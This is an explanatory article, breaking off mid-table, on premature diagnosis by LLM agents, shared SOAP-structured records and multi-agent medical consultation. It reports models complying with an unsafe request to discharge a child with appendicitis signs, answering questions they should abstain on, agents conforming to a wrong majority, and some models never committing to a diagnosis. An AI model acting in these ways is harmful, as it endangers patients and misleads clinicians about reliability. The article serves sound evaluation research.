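# Structured shared clinical records as a guard against premature diagnosis by LLM agents

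## What are premature diagnostic commitment and a structured shared record?

In medical artificial intelligence, a structured shared record is a document with fixed fields that several AI programs use to work on one patient's case. It has an evidence section for what the patient reports and what examinations and tests find, and a diagnosis section for the diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the treatment plan. Some designs add a gate, a rule that keeps the diagnosis section closed until the evidence section meets a condition. The gate is meant to prevent premature diagnostic commitment, which is settling on a diagnosis before the available evidence supports it.

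In an invented example of premature diagnostic commitment, a 61-year-old man tells an intake program that he has had a burning feeling behind his breastbone for two weeks, mostly after dinner. He took medicine for acid reflux some years ago, and the program concludes that the reflux has come back. It asks about coffee, spicy food and lying down after meals, gets a yes to two of them, and recommends an antacid. His answers are all true and all fit reflux, but the program never asks what he does after dinner. He walks home uphill from his daughter's house, and the burning starts on the hill and fades when he stops to rest. That pattern points to angina, pain from a heart muscle short of blood, and one question would have revealed it.

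### Premature closure and anchoring

Clinicians call this error premature closure. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3* (2025), a guide to clinical reasoning from the University of California, San Francisco, defines it as accepting a working diagnosis as final too early and not pursuing the work-up any further. In a related error, anchoring, the clinician gives an early piece of information too much weight and keeps reasoning from it after new findings arrive. PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes premature closure, which is diagnosing from preliminary or incomplete information, from anchoring, which is failing to reconsider when conflicting information comes in. The program's error with the man with chest pain was premature closure. It would have been anchoring if he had mentioned the hill unprompted and the program had recorded it as "reflux,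 worse on exertion".

These errors tend to occur together. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* reports a significant association between anchoring and premature closure, and between anchoring and a late correct diagnosis. Newman-Toker (2013) discusses a case with both errors in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy showed inflamed blood vessels, and his doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis. He felt better on steroids, which also relieve the swelling around brain tumours. Scan after scan showed the masses growing, yet nobody reconsidered the diagnosis until he returned four months later and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. A review of the case found that the diagnosis had changed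 from "provisional" to "certain" both in the clinicians' minds and in the chart. This matters for efforts to solve the problem with better records, because a written diagnosis can come to seem certain simply by being copied from one note to the next. Newman-Toker suggested attaching a grade of certainty to every diagnosis.

Premature closure was the most common cause of the 100 diagnostic errors examined in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), 90 of which had injured the patient. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (Watari, Tokuda and colleagues, 2022), 130 physicians recalled their most memorable error and picked the biases behind it from a list of ten. They picked anchoring in 60.0% of cases and premature closure in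 58.5%. Other counts are lower. *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, also from Japan, reports fewer premature closures than earlier work, and *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports 24 among 166 biases seen in simulations, or 14.5%. These percentages measure different things. Watari and colleagues' figure is a share of remembered errors, with about three biases to each error, while the nursing figure is a share of all biases observed. In most of these studies, someone who already knows the outcome assigns the label in retrospect.

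*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of that difficulty with an experiment in which 58 medical students diagnosed twelve written cases. Some cases contained a distractor, a salient and true detail that suggests the wrong disease, at either the start or the end. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the distractor was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. On a scale where 1 is fully correct, mean accuracy was 0.27 without a distractor, 0.17 with one at the end and 0.11 with one at the start. The students also read faster when the distractor came first, by about 11% per word, as one would expect if they had already made up their minds. They did not read significantly faster when it came last.

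Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, doubts that this shows a bias. Norman argues that the distractor is clinical information to the student, and that a perfectly rational calculator would also raise the probability of the disease it suggests. Norman adds that reviewers have failed to agree on which biases are present in a case. The objection has some force against the accuracy scores, which did not differ statistically significantly between early and late distractors. It explains the reading times less well. But the reading times are only modest evidence, because the students were told to work quickly and that a first impression is often right.

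Al Essa and colleagues do not count premature closure as a bias. They regard it as the result of confidence in a misleading early hypothesis, and they blame the misleading information. This matters for the design of a shared record because postponing the diagnosis leaves the misleading finding in the evidence section, so delay can help only through the questions the system asks in the meantime.

### Language models as agents

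A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, applied the clinical term "premature closure" to these models. They define it as giving an answer or clinical guidance when it would be safer to ask for more information, abstain, refuse or refer the patient, and they found it in all five models they tested.

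Developers make an LLM into an agent by giving it a role ("you are a cardiologist"), instructions, and actions it can take, such as asking the patient a question or writing to a record. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes the agents as either cooperating towards a common goal or competing, for example by debating. If five specialist agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, they are likely to share its blind spots.

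The simplest way to connect agents is free-form dialogue, in which each agent reads what the others have written and adds a turn. The conversation so far is the only memory they share. If one agent writes "probably reflux" in its first turn, every later agent reads those words mixed in with the patient's answers.

### The SOAP note

Designers of medical systems have borrowed the SOAP note, a form doctors already use, to keep findings separate from opinions. It has four sections. Subjective holds what the patient reports, and Objective holds what the clinician can observe or measure. Assessment holds the diagnosis or analysis, and Plan holds the proposed treatment and next steps. For the man with chest pain, the burning goes under Subjective and his blood pressure goes under Objective. Reflux goes under Assessment, ideally with angina listed as an alternative.

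The format comes from the physician Lawrence Weed. According to *For Whom the Note Scrolls*, Weed was teaching at Yale in the 1950s and worried about how haphazardly residents collected and recorded patient data. Notes at the time covered all of a patient's problems together. In papers from 1964 and 1968, Weed proposed the problem-oriented medical record, in which each problem gets its own subjective, objective, assessment and plan entries. By 1973, 73% of US medical schools taught some form of it, according to *Problem-oriented documentation*. Weed held that the structure of a record influences how clinicians think, and designers of shared records for agents make the same assumption about agents. In Weed's system, clinicians build a database on the patient before they list the problems. *Enhancing mental health care*, which adapts the system to psychiatry, stresses that the database should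 include symptoms the clinician has asked about and found absent. If these are left blank, a reader can't tell whether the symptom was absent or nobody asked.

The sections follow the order of clinical reasoning. A clinician gathers reports and measurements, forms an assessment from them, and bases a plan on the assessment. *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025) tests whether agents can identify a patient's problems from only the Subjective and Objective sections. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports interviews in which physicians described gathering information methodically before inferring a diagnosis, and presents an agent built to write the note in the same order.

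Still, the order of a note may not match the order of its writer's reasoning. That note-writing agent starts from the transcript of a conversation, so the order in which it writes the sections cannot affect which questions the patient heard. A doctor can also settle on reflux in the first minute and write it down last. UCSF CODEX describes diagnosis as a loop, in which clinicians build a working diagnosis and re-evaluate it as information comes in. Writers can also put material under the wrong heading. *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education* gives the example of a student who wrote "appearing fluid overloaded" under the physical examination, where the finding was pitting oedema of the legs (swelling that keeps the dent of a finger). The student had written an interpretation where evidence belongs, and anyone reading the note afterwards would take it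 for a finding.

### The blackboard

The other half of the design, the blackboard architecture, is older than language models. Specialist programs share a common store of information instead of sending each other messages, much as experts might work around a real blackboard, and each adds what it can when it can. *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) names Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s, as a central early example.

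Han and Zhang describe the classical blackboard system as having three parts. Knowledge sources are independent modules, each with its own expertise, and each doesn't need any information about the others. The blackboard holds the input, the partial solutions and the final answer. A control unit selects the next module to run based on the current state of the board. The modules interact only through changes to the board.

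With language models, conversation largely replaced the blackboard. Bhattacharya and Som, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, object that chat makes each agent reread an ever-longer history. They have returned to the blackboard, as have Han and Zhang. In Han and Zhang's system, an LLM control unit picks agents for each round, and those agents read the whole board and write to it. One agent criticises, another removes redundant messages, and a "decider" judges whether the board holds enough for a final answer. On six benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the system averaged 81.7%, against 80.6% for the best of the fixed multi-agent systems they compared it with. The gain is small, and none of the benchmarks involved a consultation with a patient.

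Their board is also loosely structured, since agents decide what to write on it. Bhattacharya and Som's workspace has named slots, and the software records the author and time of every entry. A shared clinical record is more structured still. It is a blackboard whose slots are the sections of a SOAP note, and the agents propose changes to it.

### What the combination is supposed to achieve

*Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, called Aegle, and claims three benefits for it: traceability, less bias and controllability. Better diagnostic accuracy would not establish any of them, because a system can name the right disease more often for many reasons, such as asking better questions.

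Traceability means that a reader can follow a diagnosis back to the findings behind it. Linking each diagnostic statement to an entry in the record, and each entry to the patient's words or a test result, provides some traceability, but a model can attach a plausible finding to a conclusion it reached another way. Altering the record would give better evidence. For example, an evaluator could delete the entry about pain when walking uphill, rerun the diagnosis, and check whether angina becomes less likely. Evaluators could also plant errors in finished consultations and time how long clinicians take to find the source, giving some the record and others a plain transcript.

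The students' experiment can be used almost unchanged to test the system for bias. An evaluator can give the system the same case with the misleading finding early and then late, and compare the diagnoses. The test varies position because of Norman's objection. Some movement towards the distractor may be justified, but its place in the sequence should not matter when the total evidence is the same. If the record reduces anchoring, the answers should depend less on order than they do when the agents talk freely. To measure premature closure, the evaluator can count the questions the system still asks that could overturn its leading diagnosis.

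Controllability means that the agents follow the rules and that a supervising clinician can correct them. A tester can instruct an agent to enter a diagnosis while the evidence section is still open, and count how often the system accepts one. A tester can also correct a wrong blood-pressure reading by hand, then check that the diagnosis takes account of the correction and that unrelated fields stay unchanged. Controllability depends heavily on how the designers enforce the rules. A rule written only in the instructions fails whenever the model doesn't follow it. In Bhattacharya and Som's system, the planning agents have no connection to the software tools, so nothing they write can trigger one.

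### Completeness and sufficiency

A gate on diagnosis could open on either of two easily confused conditions, completeness or sufficiency. Completeness means that every required field has an entry or a mark that the information is unavailable. Sufficiency means that the evidence distinguishes one diagnosis from its plausible alternatives. Chen and colleagues conflate the two when they let diagnosis begin once the mandatory fields are full and call the result "sufficient evidence".

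Suppose the program that saw the man with chest pain had been obliged to fill in a form first.

| Field | Entry | What it says about reflux and angina |
|---|---|---|
| Present illness | Burning behind the breastbone, two weeks, mostly after dinner | Fits both |
| Past history | Acid reflux, took medicine for it | Favours reflux a little, does not exclude angina |
| Physical examination | Normal | Fits both |
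| Tests | Heart tracing at rest, normal | Fits both, since the tracing is often normal between attacks of angina |

Every field in the form is filled in, so the record would pass a completeness check. But it lacks the information needed to distinguish a minor problem from a dangerous heart condition, because the form has no field for what triggers the pain.

Evidence can also be sufficient for a decision while most of a standard history is still blank. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026), in *Clarifying the muddle*, describe a physician who sees a raised ST segment, an abnormality on the heart tracing, and sends the patient straight to coronary care. Waiting to complete the history would do harm. They argue more generally that under time pressure, a less thorough way of reasoning can be more useful.

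Software can check whether a record is complete by looking for blanks, but to check whether it is sufficient, somebody has to name the competing diagnoses and ask which of them each finding favours. Al Essa and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which distracting information did not mislead physicians who knew the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases. Such knowledge would have prompted the question about the hill. An agent that is not allowed to consider any diagnosis until the form is full has no particular reason to ask that question unless the form includes it.

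## How often do language models diagnose too early?

Measured rates range from 5% to 99% of cases, partly because researchers define "too early" differently. Some ask questions that have no right answer and count how often the model answers anyway. Others reveal a case one finding at a time and record when the model commits to a diagnosis. Others make the model request each finding and check which ones it never requested.

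### Questions with no right answer

Handler and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MedQA (US licensing exams) and AfriMed-QA (African medical schools) and deleted the correct option from half of them. They told five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to pick the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models picked a wrong one 55% to 81% of the time on MedQA and 53% to 82% of the time on AfriMed-QA.

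The researchers then added a safety prompt, an instruction to abstain unless highly confident. The average share of impossible MedQA questions that the models answered fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions, but they still answered between 42% and 65% of the impossible ones.

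Exam questions with a missing option represent consultations poorly, because the model can't gather more information and exam questions normally have a right answer. Handler and colleagues came closer to practice by testing five models on 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection with scoring criteria written by physicians. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a rubric, decided whether each reply reached a conclusion prematurely. The models did so in 21% to 45% of conversations, and a safety prompt lowered their rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

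Those averages combine two kinds of vague question on which the models performed very differently. The models closed prematurely on 73% to 96% of questions that lacked context but looked harmless, and on 5% to 36% of those that lacked context but might be urgent. For example, when one patient described little more than recurrent hand tremors, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Handler and colleagues suggest that models learn to react to urgency because training data contain many clear signals of it. Noticing that information is missing takes a different ability, because the model has to judge whether it can answer at all.

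That explanation is plausible, but the scoring also contributes to the gap. The judge counted a reply to a harmless-looking question as premature if it answered without seeking clarification, and a reply to an urgent one as premature if it gave advice without sending the patient for appropriate care. Without asking any questions, a model could pass the urgent test by telling everyone to go to hospital, so the low rate there is weak evidence that models notice missing information. The high rate on harmless-looking questions is more worrying, because a case like the man's burning chest after dinner looks harmless until someone asks about the hill.

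Physicians had also written 191 queries meant to provoke unsafe answers. The models gave inappropriate guidance on 59% to 91% of these, and on 51% to 82% with the safety prompt. One query described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and told the model to write discharge notes. Four of the five models complied, and some of them named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. This failure is dangerous, but the models were following a bad instruction, so the 78% average on these queries is not a rate of premature diagnosis.

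### Exam cases revealed in pieces

*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of when a model sees the diagnostic question. Its benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces such as the main complaint, the medical history and the laboratory results, and gives the model one piece per turn. In one version, the model sees the question and the answer options at the start and is told to wait until it has enough information. It can answer at any turn and change its answer later. In the other version, the same pieces arrive in the same order, but the question comes last.

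When the question came first, over 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. The eleven models differed widely in how often they answered from the question and options alone. Med42-70B, a model with extra medical training, did so in 99.9% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 5.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

The harm from early answers depended on whether the model later corrected them. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were right 76.5% of the time, but after revisions its accuracy reached 94.8% by the final turn, close to the 95.0% it scored when the question came last. Its early answers would have done little harm if nobody had acted on them before the end. Med42-70B started at 38.5% and reached only 68.3%, compared with 79.0% when the question came last. Its early guesses seem to have affected how it read the rest of the case, which is consistent with anchoring.

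Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an answer. In ten-turn cases, GPT-5-mini answered immediately 75.0% of the time when the results came at turn 2, but only 13.9% of the time when they came at turn 5. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases. Across all the cases with laboratory results, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right about 77% of the time, whether the results came early, in the middle or late.

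Fang and colleagues describe withholding the question as an analytic control rather than a realistic way to run a system. A medical agent has the task of diagnosing from the start. Their cases are also multiple-choice exam questions, which are tidier than patients' own accounts.

### The sufficiency boundary

A diagnosis is premature if it comes before the evidence is sufficient. The first few findings may be enough, so someone has to decide when each case reaches that point. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for all 1,050 cases in the MedEVM benchmark in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*.

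The test uses published case reports, split into single observations and kept in their original order. A case has 25.6 observations on average. The model starts with a list of ten candidate diagnoses, the confirmed one and nine plausible alternatives. After each new observation, it must either wait or give a diagnosis. A diagnosis is final, and a model that is still waiting when the observations run out fails the case.

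Let *C(t)* be the set of candidates compatible with everything revealed up to turn *t*, and let *y\** be the correct diagnosis. The sufficiency boundary is

*t\** = min { *t* : *C(t)* = { *y\** } }

In words, *t\** is the first turn at which only the correct diagnosis remains possible. Two more quantities describe any given turn. The evidence indicator *s* is 0 before *t\** and 1 from *t\** onwards. The action indicator *c* is 1 if the model gives a diagnosis and 0 if it waits. Then

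premature submission = *c* × (1 − *s*)

delayed submission = (1 − *c*) × *s*

One MedEVM case involves a 56-year-old man who gradually lost hearing in his right ear over a year. The first eight observations include an old ear operation, a dull and thickened eardrum, and a clay-like substance that surgeons found in the middle ear. The ninth, a microscopic examination, shows a tangle of branching fungal threads. That finding identifies a fungus ball and rules out the other nine candidates, so *t\** = 9.

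| Model's action | *s* | *c* | Premature | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses at turn 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 | (1 − 1) × 0 = 0 |
| Waits at turn 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 | (1 − 0) × 0 = 0 |
| Diagnoses at turn 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 |
| Waits at turn 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 × (1 − 1) = 0 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 |

These formulas don't take into account whether the diagnosis is right. For example, a diagnosis of "fungus ball" at turn 7 is premature even though it is correct, while a wrong diagnosis of "fluid in the middle ear" at turn 9 still counts as on time. Feng and colleagues measure timing separately from accuracy because a lucky guess would get full marks if only accuracy counted.

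The test covered nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model committed before, at or after the boundary, or never committed, with reasoning mode off. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it acts.

| Model | Before *t\** | At *t\** | After *t\** | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
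| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35 | 37 | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50 | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41 | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37 | 46 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | 27 | 11 | 37 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16 | 44 | 7 | 34 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17 | 44 | 8 | 31 |

Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, almost always diagnosed too early. DeepSeek and the two Kimi models had the lowest rates of early diagnosis, but they never gave a diagnosis in about a third of cases. Every model diagnosed at the boundary in fewer than half of its cases. Even if a diagnosis within two turns of the boundary counts as on time, Qwen3-8B is still premature in 96% of cases, and the number of cases without a diagnosis stays the same.

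Claude Opus 4.8 showed the strongest tendency to wait when Feng and colleagues ran it alone as a baseline for EVD-Harness, their system for checking answers. It diagnosed early in only 11.3% of cases but gave no diagnosis in 59.8%, so its accuracy was just 34.2%. It would look like one of the safest models if judged only on premature answers. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, found a similar trade-off by testing each model with and without an instruction about abstaining. Without the instruction, the vast majority of diagnoses were premature. Adding it made many more diagnoses timely, but the models also missed many altogether.

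Feng and colleagues found that models were less careful when they reasoned before acting. With reasoning mode on, seven models diagnosed early in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early diagnosis rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the accuracy of the diagnoses it gave fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy fell in every model except Qwen3-8B, which had already been diagnosing early in nearly every case without reasoning mode.

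#### Order and misleading findings

Changing only the order of the observations before *t\** altered 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes. Early stopping could account for much of this, because a model that commits before *t\** may have seen different observations in each order. When both runs lasted until *t\**, and the model had therefore seen the same evidence, outcomes still differed in 6% to 21% of cases. This range excludes Qwen3-8B, which reached that point in too few cases. Order may not explain all of the remaining difference either. When Feng and colleagues separately reassigned the letters A to J among the same ten diagnoses, 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes changed. The models' decisions are generally unstable, and the order of the evidence is one of several irrelevant factors that can change them.

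Misleading findings had a more lasting effect. For 318 cases, the researchers wrote a weak and a strong version of a finding that favoured a chosen wrong diagnosis. Inserting the strong version early reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points compared with the weak one. Even after the models had seen all the original evidence, they gave the wrong diagnosis a probability 4.4 to 12.5 percentage points higher with the strong version than with the weak one.

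Norman's point that some movement towards a misleading finding is rational applies to findings that arrive before the boundary. It is much weaker afterwards, when the evidence has already excluded the alternatives. In one case, X-ray dye injected into a woman's uterus had shown up in her bowel, which identified an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the intestine. The misleading finding inserted after that was an inflamed cervix, which she may well have had too, but it doesn't explain the dye. Across the cases, strong misleading findings inserted after the boundary made the models rank the correct diagnosis first 3.9 to 17.9 percentage points less often.

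#### Limits of the benchmark

MedEVM gives the model ten candidate diagnoses, whereas a clinician has to think of them. It also supplies observations regardless of what the model does, so it can show that a model stopped before receiving a crucial finding, but not that it failed to ask for one.

Language models also set the boundaries. Three marked *t\** independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three chose the same turn. This filter probably favours cases with one unmistakable finding, such as the fungal threads. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed a sample of 200 cases and judged 94.0% accurately annotated. The boundary tends to come late, at turn 21.3 on average, because every alternative has to be excluded first. Doctors often have good reason to act sooner, as with the patient who goes straight to coronary care because of his heart tracing.

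The rates also depend on the set-up. Kimi-K2.6 diagnosed early in 17.0% of cases in the main experiment, but in 49.6% when it served as a baseline for EVD-Harness. The pattern of errors in both directions is more reliable than any single percentage.

### When the model has to ask

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases written by a haematologist. Each case had three rounds, running from the first clinic visit to the definitive laboratory work. At every turn, the model either requested one item of information or committed to a diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%.

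The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third, where they made an average of 1.8 requests. The third round contained the molecular and genetic results that treatment depends on. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that asking for more would have raised a given model's score, because a stronger model may be better at both asking for information and interpreting it.

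Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 65.6% remained so in the third. But the marking became stricter each round. A broad label such as acute myeloid leukaemia could earn full marks early on, while the last round required the molecular subtype. About half of the diagnoses that started out correct also later lost full marks, mostly because they lacked that detail. The 65.6% therefore includes both models that stuck to a wrong disease and models that named the right disease but never made it more specific.

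A supervisor would have trouble spotting these failures by reading the models' reasoning, because it can be sound given the available evidence and still omit a test the model didn't order. An LLM judge rated 91% of the reasoning records as high quality and found errors such as anchoring or premature closure in only 8.8%. The judge's list of errors didn't include incomplete work-ups, which the study measured separately.

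More turns help only if the model asks useful questions. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, let GPT-5.5 request facts about 181 cases and checked its diagnosis after each request. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. Ling then showed the model each complete case, without the diagnosis, and had it choose the most useful facts. With three of those facts, it was right in 73.5%. The comparison somewhat favors choosing in hindsight, because the complete case reveals which tests were informative. But even after twelve requests, the model was right in only 52.5% of cases. A quarter of its requests asked for information it already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the case. In 64.6% of cases, its first six requests did not obtain the fact it ranked most useful in hindsight.

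### Missing knowledge, overconfidence or a habit of answering?

Missing medical knowledge explains some of the errors, especially in small models. OLMo-2-7B, one of the models in MINT, got only 46.5% of the MedQA cases right even when it saw all the evidence. Missing knowledge can't be the main explanation for stronger models' errors, because those models do well on the same cases when they see all the evidence. Feng and colleagues tested this by taking cases in which a model had committed early to a wrong diagnosis and showing it the evidence up to *t\**. The model then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of those cases, depending on the model. Accuracy also rose when Natural Gate, an experimental rule, blocked every answer before *t\**.

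Overconfidence and a habit of answering are harder to tell apart. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. An overconfident model gives a high probability to a wrong diagnosis. A model with a habit of answering may state a diagnosis even when it gives it a low probability, because its training favours a response. Overconfidence calls for probabilities that better match how often the model is right, while the habit calls for training in when to ask or abstain. Hu and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, since admitting uncertainty receives no credit.

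There is evidence that both overconfidence and habit lead models to diagnose too early. The Qwen models in MedEVM were overconfident in reasoning mode. They put nearly all the probability on their leading diagnosis, yet only 11% to 38% of the diagnoses they gave were right. Habit seems a better explanation for Med42-70B, which answered before it had learned anything about the patient. It also seems to explain errors on exam questions with no right answer, because a short instruction to abstain cut the error rate by up to 46 points without adding any medical knowledge.

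Models can also wait too long. In one control experiment, Feng and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the patient evidence but showed it only its two most recent actions instead of all of them. The share of cases it never answered fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. A long run of "wait" actions in the history apparently made another "wait" more likely, whatever the evidence showed.

*When to Stop Asking* (2026) reports a "factor coverage bias", in which models treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that they can reach a conclusion. It offers this bias as an explanation for why models conclude too soon when they have many findings that don't settle the question, and keep asking when they have a few that do. If agents share this bias, a record with every field filled in could itself encourage a premature diagnosis.

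## What goes wrong when medical agents talk freely?

Several medical AI systems have language model agents give each other second opinions, a common remedy for a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too soon. This works when one agent notices what another has missed. But agents in a discussion tend to adopt the majority's answer whether it is right or wrong, and they often lose evidence when they summarise each other's views.

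### How the discussions work

*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou et al., 2023) describes a system that answers multiple-choice questions in five stages. The model first names the specialties relevant to the question and its answer options, usually seven. It then writes an analysis as each specialist. Another call to the model condenses the analyses into a report. The specialists vote on the report, and any who reject it propose changes, until all of them accept it or five rounds have passed. Finally, a decision-maker agent reads the report and picks an answer.

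*MDAgents* (Kim, Park et al., 2024) adds a triage step, in which a moderator agent rates the question's complexity. An easy question goes to a single agent. A moderate one goes to a team of specialist agents that exchange messages over several rounds, with feedback from the moderator when they disagree. For a hard question, several teams work in sequence and write reports. A decision-maker then answers from the discussion or the reports.

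The best argument for these designs is that different roles bring out different knowledge. With GPT-3.5, Tang and colleagues' system answered 64.1% of MedQA questions correctly when its six agents had different specialties, compared with 59.2% when all six had the same one. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exams, the difference was only 1.2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' system had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks, though it was tested on just 50 questions from each. Adding a moderator's review raised its average accuracy from 71.8% to 77.6%.

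Discussion seems to contribute less than the specialists' separate analyses. When Tang and colleagues added their stages one at a time, accuracy on MedQA rose from 55% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 62% with the specialists' analyses, 65% with the report and 67% with the consultation, the first stage in which the specialists discussed the case. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents didn't keep improving the results, and their system did best with three.

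### Correction and groupthink

*Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* shows that discussion among agents can both correct errors and cause them. Its agents read only the Subjective and Objective sections of 420 hospital notes, chosen so that at least one diagnosis the patient had was not named in the text. For each note, the system had to decide whether the patient had heart failure, acute kidney injury or sepsis. A manager agent picked five specialists, who answered yes or no independently. If fewer than four agreed, they read each other's reasoning and answered again, for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, a new team replaced them, up to twice, and after that the manager decided.

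In one case, a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen from 1.3 to 1.4 mg/dl. The nephrologist agent diagnosed acute kidney injury. The internal medicine agent pointed out that the rise was smaller than the 0.3 mg/dl that the diagnostic criteria require, and the nephrologist agent changed its answer. In another case, creatinine had fallen from 1.3 to 1.0 mg/dl, and the cardiologist agent correctly answered that the patient didn't have acute kidney injury. After other agents stressed the low urine output, the cardiologist agent revised its answer "to align with the majority opinion".

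Overall, the team did barely better than a single agent using the same model. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, was 0.502, compared with 0.493. Across all three conditions, the team made 360 errors in 1,260 judgements, and the single agent made 366. The teams averaged only 1.06 to 1.21 rounds, so at least four of the five specialists usually agreed from the start.

The cardiologist agent abandoned a correct answer after it read its peers' conclusions, even though the discussion began with evidence that was separate from any diagnosis and the falling creatinine values were available throughout. Keeping evidence in its own section of a shared record therefore doesn't stop groupthink if agents can also read each other's opinions.

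### Why agreement is a poor sign of accuracy

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents adopt the majority's answer. It used a simplified version of the MedAgents procedure, with three agents and one round of consultation. Each agent answered a question, read a report that combined all three analyses, and answered again. When one agent was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer, the lone agent switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases.

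Consultation made the agents unanimous more often, but their agreement became a weaker sign that an answer was correct. Nguyen Van and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer has more agreement behind it than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. A score of 50 is no better than chance. The AUROC was between 62 and 69 before consultation, depending on the model and question set, and between 54 and 57 afterwards. A simulation showed that dissenters joining the majority, whether or not it is right, could cause this drop on its own.

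A unanimous final vote can mislead a clinician who doesn't know whether the agents agreed from the start. On MedQA, unanimous answers after consultation were right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had initially split two to one.

On Vietnamese exam questions, agreement among the agents still became less useful even when three different models replaced three copies of one, or when the agents read each other's full analyses instead of a summary. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer was at least as accurate as consultation in most settings. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, this simpler method scored 86.3% with five model calls, while consultation scored 83.3% with nine.

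*The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of debate among agents outside medicine, attributes conformity largely to training on human feedback, which is meant to make models helpful and harmless but can also discourage them from disagreeing. If that is right, giving agents specialist titles will do little to stop them from conforming.

### An audit of 14,400 cases

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentAudit*, looked inside the discussions of six systems. They included MedAgents, MDAgents and four others:

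- In ColaCare, doctor agents review a draft conclusion that another agent has synthesised.
- In MAC, general medical experts debate under a supervisor, who decides whether they have reached consensus.
- In HealthcareAgent, reviewers check a preliminary analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.
- In ReConcile, agents revise their answers after reading their peers' explanations, then vote, with more confident votes counting for more.

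Gu and colleagues ran each system on 100 questions from each of the six datasets, three of which contained written questions and three questions about medical images. They repeated this with four language models, which gave 14,400 cases. A separate auditor agent checked the discussions step by step for ten types of failure without changing them. It ran on Gemini-3-Flash, one of the four models tested, so in a quarter of the cases the same model produced and audited the discussion. Six clinicians reviewed 400 of the auditor's decisions, with three clinicians on each. Measured against the clinicians' majority view, the auditor caught 96.5% of failures and cleared 80.8% of the steps that had none. Its F1 score was 0.845 and its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.730. By these figures, the clinicians rejected roughly a quarter of the failures it flagged, so the rates below are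 approximate.

| Failure | What the auditor looked for | Rate |
|---|---|---|
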